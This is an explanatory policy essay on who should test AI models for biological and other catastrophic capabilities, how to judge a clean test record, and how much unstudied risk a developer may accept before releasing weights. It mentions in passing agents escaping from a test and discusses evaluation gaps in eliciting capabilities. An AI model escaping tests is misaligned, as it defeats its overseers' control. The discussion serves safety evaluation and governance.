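Researchers have used several arrangements for deciding what to study or disclose.

| Arrangement | Who judges | On what information | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group's own policy (MIRI, 2018) | The group itself | Its full findings, and a guess at what others would do with them | Staff can argue internally, but outsiders don't know what there is to appeal about |
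| Voluntary agreement among scientists | The people able to do the work | Whatever they tell one another | Members can reopen the question or leave, but the public has no vote |
| Review by a funder or institution | Officials and expert reviewers | A written proposal, before there are any results | Usually the applicant, and rarely the people who would bear the risk |

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI, a non-profit, was then studying the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, and it couldn't predict whether its ideas would also help people build more powerful AI. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more reliable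 but no faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent image classifiers even though nobody needs it to run one.

MIRI wanted secrecy partly so that its staff would investigate more. Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could develop an idea first and decide later whether to release it. A promise not to publish can therefore lead researchers to study ideas they would otherwise avoid. For the same reason, a rule requiring them to publish everything could leave some dangers unstudied.

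However, MIRI also gave reasons unrelated to hazards. It wanted to spend less time explaining itself, and it thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to most people. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost". Those researchers also couldn't tell which questions MIRI had already answered. And the policy didn't stop other groups from finding and publishing the same ideas.

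A voluntary agreement covers more people. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety concerns. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted less than a year, and the agreement included a way to end it.

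Such agreements work best when few people can do the experiment and they know one another. It is also unclear who should have a vote. If only those able to do the work can vote, scientists who gave it up because they thought it too dangerous lose their say, and enthusiasts become a majority. This rule could exclude the researchers who abandoned their work towards mirror cells. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a case for including everyone the work would affect. Millions of people can't easily judge a technical proposal, but they might at least choose some of the people who do.

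Funders and institutions can refuse money or permission, but they judge a proposal before anyone knows the result, which is how two committees came to approve the mousepox experiment. A scientist turned down by one funder may also be able to try another. If one lenient funder is enough, the unilateralist's curse applies again. The same is true of countries, since a project banned in nineteen can move to a twentieth. AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so they can avoid this kind of review.

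Reviewers also see only the studies that somebody has proposed, so they can reject a dangerous project but have trouble noticing when nobody has proposed a necessary one.

### Giving dangerous studies to a few public bodies

Governments could assign the most dangerous studies to a small number of secure public institutions, so that fewer groups decide whether to run them. If only two bodies may run a study, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19%, compared with 65% for ten groups. These institutions could afford better security than a university laboratory, and staff with clearances could check answers about nuclear weapons. A named body would also have to explain why it hadn't tested for something. But the gain depends on nobody else running the studies, which a government can't ensure once a model's weights are public.

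The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart come closest to this role today. The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American laboratories, as counted in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, were taking part voluntarily. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards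 or none, and the agreements allow classified testing.

That is better access than most outside testers get, but the public now learns little from it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and that the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. By November the center had no permanent head, and two former officials said that the White House had become involved in supervising it and that staff had been asked to report there informally (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)).

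Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, since a well-funded center with influence over the government could still share none of its findings with anyone outside the government.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer says it has almost six times the American center's funding, over three times its staff and more influence within its own government. Recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is a good reason to have more than one such body, since those weaknesses might have gone unnoticed or unpublished if the American center had been the only one. In October 2026 the UK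 government promised its institute another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

Concentrating the work has other drawbacks. A thief who breaks into one institution could get results on every company's models. A small staff shares blind spots, and no budget covers every test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the American center to start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them and write tests for those. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but capabilities outside those priorities may stay unstudied everywhere if other groups assume the government is studying them. The institution should therefore publish a broad list of what it has decided not to test.

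Both institutes also need the developers' cooperation, because no law makes a company hand over its model. An institute that publishes a damaging result may find the next agreement harder to negotiate. A legal right of access would fix this more reliably than a larger budget.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. According to the government's description, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will first work on detecting emerging biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

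These tasks are useful whether or not AI turns out to help attackers. A vaccine that arrives sooner also saves lives in a natural outbreak, and nobody has to create a dangerous model to develop it. But the first tasks don't include measuring how much a model would help someone make a weapon. It would be a mistake for other groups to assume from the lab's name that somebody is now doing that work.

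OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Up to two thirds of the lab's £300 million comes from these two companies, mostly as access to their own products. Their support gives the lab tools it might not otherwise afford, and using a model to look for new outbreaks creates little conflict of interest. The conflict would be much greater if the lab had to decide whether the same model was safe to sell. If the lab takes on such tests, public money should pay for them.

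### What rival countries can share

Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring AI, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Most countries have no comparable institute and no leading developer to negotiate with. Their citizens would suffer in a pandemic as much as anyone, but their governments have to accept British or American conclusions about the danger, when they hear them at all. A government that distrusts those conclusions may set up its own secret programme, which would raise n, the number of groups, by one.

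The 2026 Singapore Consensus suggests what rivals could share instead. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries, and its contributors include staff of American and Chinese AI companies and of the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes. It describes "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can do research together with little to lose, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Its examples include risk thresholds, some risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, and ways to verify that others are keeping their commitments. It also recommends shared reporting of incidents.

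A threshold is easy to share because it defines how much danger is too much without revealing how to reach it. Incident reports are also easy to share, and if one company reports that its agents escaped from a test, its rivals can fix the same weakness before their own agents find it. Tests are harder to share because elicitation methods can be sensitive and a rival could use a detailed test as a training target. Countries could still exchange the general design of a biology test, how to score it and how to contain the model, while keeping the hazardous questions and the best elicitation methods secret.

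The consensus also describes testing systems that hide a model's parameters from the evaluator and the exact tests from the developer. An institute could use such a system to test a foreign company's model if the company agreed, though engineers still have to make these systems efficient enough for routine use. A country with no leading AI company could then check for the dangers that worry it most, including any that the British and American institutes had left out.

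## How much unstudied risk is acceptable

Some dangers will remain unstudied however well governments divide up the testing, because nobody has the resources to test for everything and some tests are too dangerous to run. Developers will still want to launch their models, so someone has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what people know about it. A developer may have measured the risk and found it low, or measured it and still be very unsure, as Hong and colleagues were after their laboratory trial. Or nobody may have measured it.

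People often treat an unmeasured risk as zero, usually without meaning to. A committee adds up the risks for which it has figures, and a danger without a figure adds nothing to the total. *Missing data as data* illustrates the mistake with a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents answer and report no burglaries, burglary there is probably rare. If only 10% answer, it is harder to be sure. If nobody sends out the survey, the absence of reports is no evidence that burglary is rare.

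The opposite mistake is to treat every untested ability as a likely catastrophe. Every new model has more untested abilities than anyone could list, and a pessimist can imagine any of them leading to catastrophe, so a rule based on this assumption would forbid every launch. Applied consistently, it would also forbid cancelling a launch, because nobody has tested what would happen without the model either.

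Decisions about unstudied risk have to rely on rough estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, and points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers commonly work with imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. They have no alternative when they must decide, because doing nothing is also a choice.

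### What a clean record can show

If an AI model goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory accidents. Suppose testers try 60 times to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and its safeguards stop them every time. The safeguards could still fail in up to about 5% of attempts. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit falls to 1%. A developer that runs no trials can't set a limit, because it would see no failures whatever the true rate was.

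A limit of 5% is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that the chance of any success in 100 attempts was no more than 1%, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

The limit is an upper bound, though, not an estimate of the actual rate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more common than they are. If none of the 30 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the rule still allows a rate of up to one in ten, even when doctors would consider that side effect implausible.

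The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) reports that researchers who actively look for side effects find substantially more of them than those who use passive methods. If testers recognize only half of a model's dangerous answers, 60 trials with no recorded failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%.

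A more serious problem is that the trials cover only the method the testers used, so repeating them cannot show what the model could do with a better one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

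Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can prove that a model has a capability but can't put an upper limit on what it can do. They are right that a clean result doesn't prove a capability is absent, but as the earlier calculation showed, it does make the capability less likely. How much less likely depends on how good the search was, which nobody can reliably judge.

Relying on trials alone to show that a disaster is very rare is impractical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. To show this by trials alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. Engineers therefore have to rely largely on reasoning about parts and backup systems,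 and that reasoning could be wrong.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The overall chance is

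P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues assumed only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument was flawed, and the total still came to about one in a million.

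Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. One analysis of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States could destroy the Earth had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

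The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the fact that similar collisions in nature had not destroyed the Earth. But nobody would be here to observe it if they had, so the Earth's survival didn't show that the risk was low. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The people who had relied on the earlier case were lucky that its conclusion was right, because they didn't know the argument was flawed.

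A later collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, prompted fears that it would create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who assessed this danger spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Like Fouchier's one in 33 billion, a number that small adds almost nothing to the case for safety. His published analysis was more convincing because it gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. Theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar black holes from natural collisions would then have detectable effects. If that argument failed too, the survival of very dense stars implies that a black hole could only consume the Earth extremely slowly.

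AI developers rarely claim that a risk is as low as one in a billion, and correcting for the chance that a safety argument is wrong hardly changes an estimate that is already 5%. The correction matters more when a company calls a risk negligible because, for example, novices can't do the laboratory work. That argument relies on trials of older models, and the chance that it fails for a new one is surely much greater than one in a thousand. An unstudied risk has no safety argument to correct, so the developer has to make a rough estimate.

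Critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection, that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply about AI in general, but it does not apply to every untested ability. For a specific ability, it is more useful to ask whether there is a plausible way it could cause harm. A developer whose models keep getting better at biology has a clear reason to worry that they could help someone work with dangerous viruses, but no comparable reason to worry about their untested knowledge of medieval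 poetry.

### Four standards for one release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model's weights, and nobody has tested whether an attacker could retrain it to help make a biological weapon. All the figures here are invented. Staff guess there is a 5% chance that an attacker could. If so, the release adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and copies stay in use for ten years. Either way, the release saves four lives a year by speeding up medical research.

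The developer could spend three months testing the model first. If the result was bad, it could spend another three months retraining the model without the dangerous material. For simplicity, we assume that both steps work perfectly.

| Standard | What the developer has to ask | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Which choice has the best results on average? | Release now |
| Precautionary principle, strong version | Has anyone shown that the release is safe? | Don't release |
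| Risk threshold | Is the estimated risk below a limit set in advance? | It depends on whose limit |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would more precautions cost far more than they are worth? | Test first |

**Expected value.** If the capability is real, the release will cause ten deaths on average over ten years, so a 5% chance that it is real amounts to half an expected death. Testing first delays the medical benefits by three months, which leads to one death, so the developer should release the model now. The answer reverses if the chance is 20%, because testing then prevents two deaths and leads to about 1.2. The example also leaves out pandemics. If one attack in a thousand started a pandemic that killed ten million people, the average attack would kill 11,000, and testing would prevent 5.5 deaths even at a 5% chance. A developer that has not studied the capability will struggle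 to judge whether to include that possibility.

**The precautionary principle.** Under the weak version, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take sensible precautions, which would favour testing first. Under the strong version, whoever wants to do something that could be catastrophic must first show that it is safe. The developer has not shown this, so it must keep the weights private. Even testing may not satisfy the strong version. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and once the weights are public, attackers can find them nearly as well. A strict regulator could therefore block every capable open-weight model indefinitely, which in this example would lose four lives a year. The principle is attractive because it doesn't require a probability, and the developer doesn't have one.

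A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Here, the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is one in 20,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that found very different limits for accidents of that size. In Britain, regulators of dangerous cargo consider one in 10,000 a year unacceptable and one in a million acceptable, so the release would fall in between. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, even one in a billion is unacceptable, and the release would be 50,000 times riskier than that.

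Many regulators also limit the risk to each individual, commonly to a one in a million chance of death a year. The release passes this test, because the average person's chance of dying in such an attack would be about one in 160 billion. But the limit makes sense for people who live near a chemical plant, not for a file that anyone in the world can download, because applied to the whole world it would allow 8,000 deaths a year.

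The total risk can also grow even if each release stays within its limit. If developers released fifty models with this level of risk, the combined chance of an attack would be about one in 400 a year. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit for all three combined. A limit on the combined risk from AI releases would make sense too, though somebody would have to divide the allowance among competing developers.

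Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no one person can determine the overall estimate. They also think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for launch decisions. For now, they recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits. This doesn't help when a capability is unstudied, because without a test the developer doesn't know whether its model exceeds the limit.

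The **as low as reasonably practicable** rule, which came from British workplace safety law in 1974, requires people to keep reducing a risk until the burden of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Regulators often apply it between two thresholds, as in the British cargo example. Testing the model first would lose about one life and save half a life on average. That two-to-one ratio is not grossly disproportionate, so the developer should test first, even though expected value favours immediate release. Critics complain that the rule is vague and can lead to harmful caution, but it has the practical advantage of making the developer look for workable precautions before arguing that the risk is small.

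Releasing this model untested would be hard to justify. Only the expected-value standard clearly favours it, and that result reverses if the guess is higher or pandemics are included. If testing were impossible, the standards would lead to more sharply different decisions. A developer following expected value would still release the model, while one following strong precaution would never release it. A developer reducing the risk as far as practicable would probably filter the training data without a test, if this could be done at a reasonable cost.

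### What developers say they will tolerate

To apply these standards, a developer would have to decide what probability of disaster it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve AI companies' safety frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI and found that none stated an acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity. At most, the companies described the harm they wanted to avoid. xAI, for example, specified more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. None of the companies gave a measurable limit on how often their safeguards could fail.

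The review covers companies' written promises, not what they did in practice, and companies often revise these documents. SaferAI had also helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework, but readers can check whether a document contains a number.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, goes a little further. The company now estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. The framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI won't launch a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". The framework doesn't give a figure for those levels, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1% chance of 50 deaths or only a one in a million chance.

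The framework is more open about what OpenAI can't study. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that OpenAI will work more with national security officials. It also treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do. These are sensible ways to handle missing evidence, but they don't determine how much unstudied risk the company will accept.

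Companies have some reason to avoid numbers, since any figure would be a rough guess that could look like a precise guarantee. But without one, outsiders can't easily tell when a standard has slipped. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Even a rough range, with the reasoning behind it, would give people something to hold a company to.

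### People who never agreed to the risk

Koessler and colleagues list consent as one possible ground for accepting a risk. A patient can agree to try an experimental drug, but a biological attack could kill people who have never used an AI model and had no chance to object to its release. Some regulators base their limits on the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, but drivers choose to drive and get something in return.

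Nobody can ask eight billion people whether they accept a risk, but a government can at least represent its own citizens. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits on risk. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set theirs, and American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where a leak could reach schools, hospitals or prisons. But a model released in one country is available in others, whose citizens have no say in the first country's rules.

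The people who lose from a delay did not agree to it either. In the example, someone dies because three months of testing delays research that would have saved them. That person matters as much as someone who dies in an attack, even though nobody will ever be able to identify them.

Developers can easily exaggerate this loss, though. If researchers could do the same work with a rival's model, or with this one on the developer's own servers, releasing the weights would save far fewer than four additional lives a year. Shipping regulators have estimated benefits from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method would miss many of the scientific advances that AI might bring. It would also count money that goes to the developer and not to the people the developer puts at risk.

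A developer that delays a release can still go ahead later, but it can't undo a release. This favours a short delay with a clear purpose, such as a three-month test, over an immediate release. It doesn't justify an indefinite delay in the hope that someone will prove the model safe, because any deaths the model could have prevented in the meantime are also irreversible.

### Recording a decision not to study

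OpenAI's framework commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A decision not to study a capability needs the same kind of record.

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights private and decides not to train a test version on data about dangerous viruses. Its record should have five entries.

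| Entry | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| The question left open | "Some biological risks" | "Could someone who trained this model on data about dangerous viruses use it to make one more contagious?" |
| The reason | "Too sensitive" | "The test version would be useful to a thief, and we would keep the weights private whatever we found" |
| The safeguards assumed | "Appropriate protections" | "We treat the model as dangerous, keep the weights on our servers and block requests for help with altering viruses" |
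| Who else the developer asked to look | "Outside experts" | "A government laboratory with secure computers, which agreed on March 3 to report by September" |
| What reopens the question | "As needed" | "A plan to release the weights, a theft, a much cheaper way to retrain models, or March 3 next year, whichever comes first" |

The developer should complete and date the record before launch, so that it can't invent a reason after something goes wrong. It should also name someone to watch for the events in the last entry. If the question is an attention hazard, the developer can show the record only to a regulator or an outside reviewer. If the government laboratory refuses to look, the record should include that.

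A developer would have trouble completing the third entry for the open-weight release. Filters on requests won't cover downloaded copies, and the developer couldn't rely on filtering the training data without testing whether attackers could undo it. If the developer in the table later decides to release its weights, the safeguards in its record will no longer work, so it has to reopen the question before the release.
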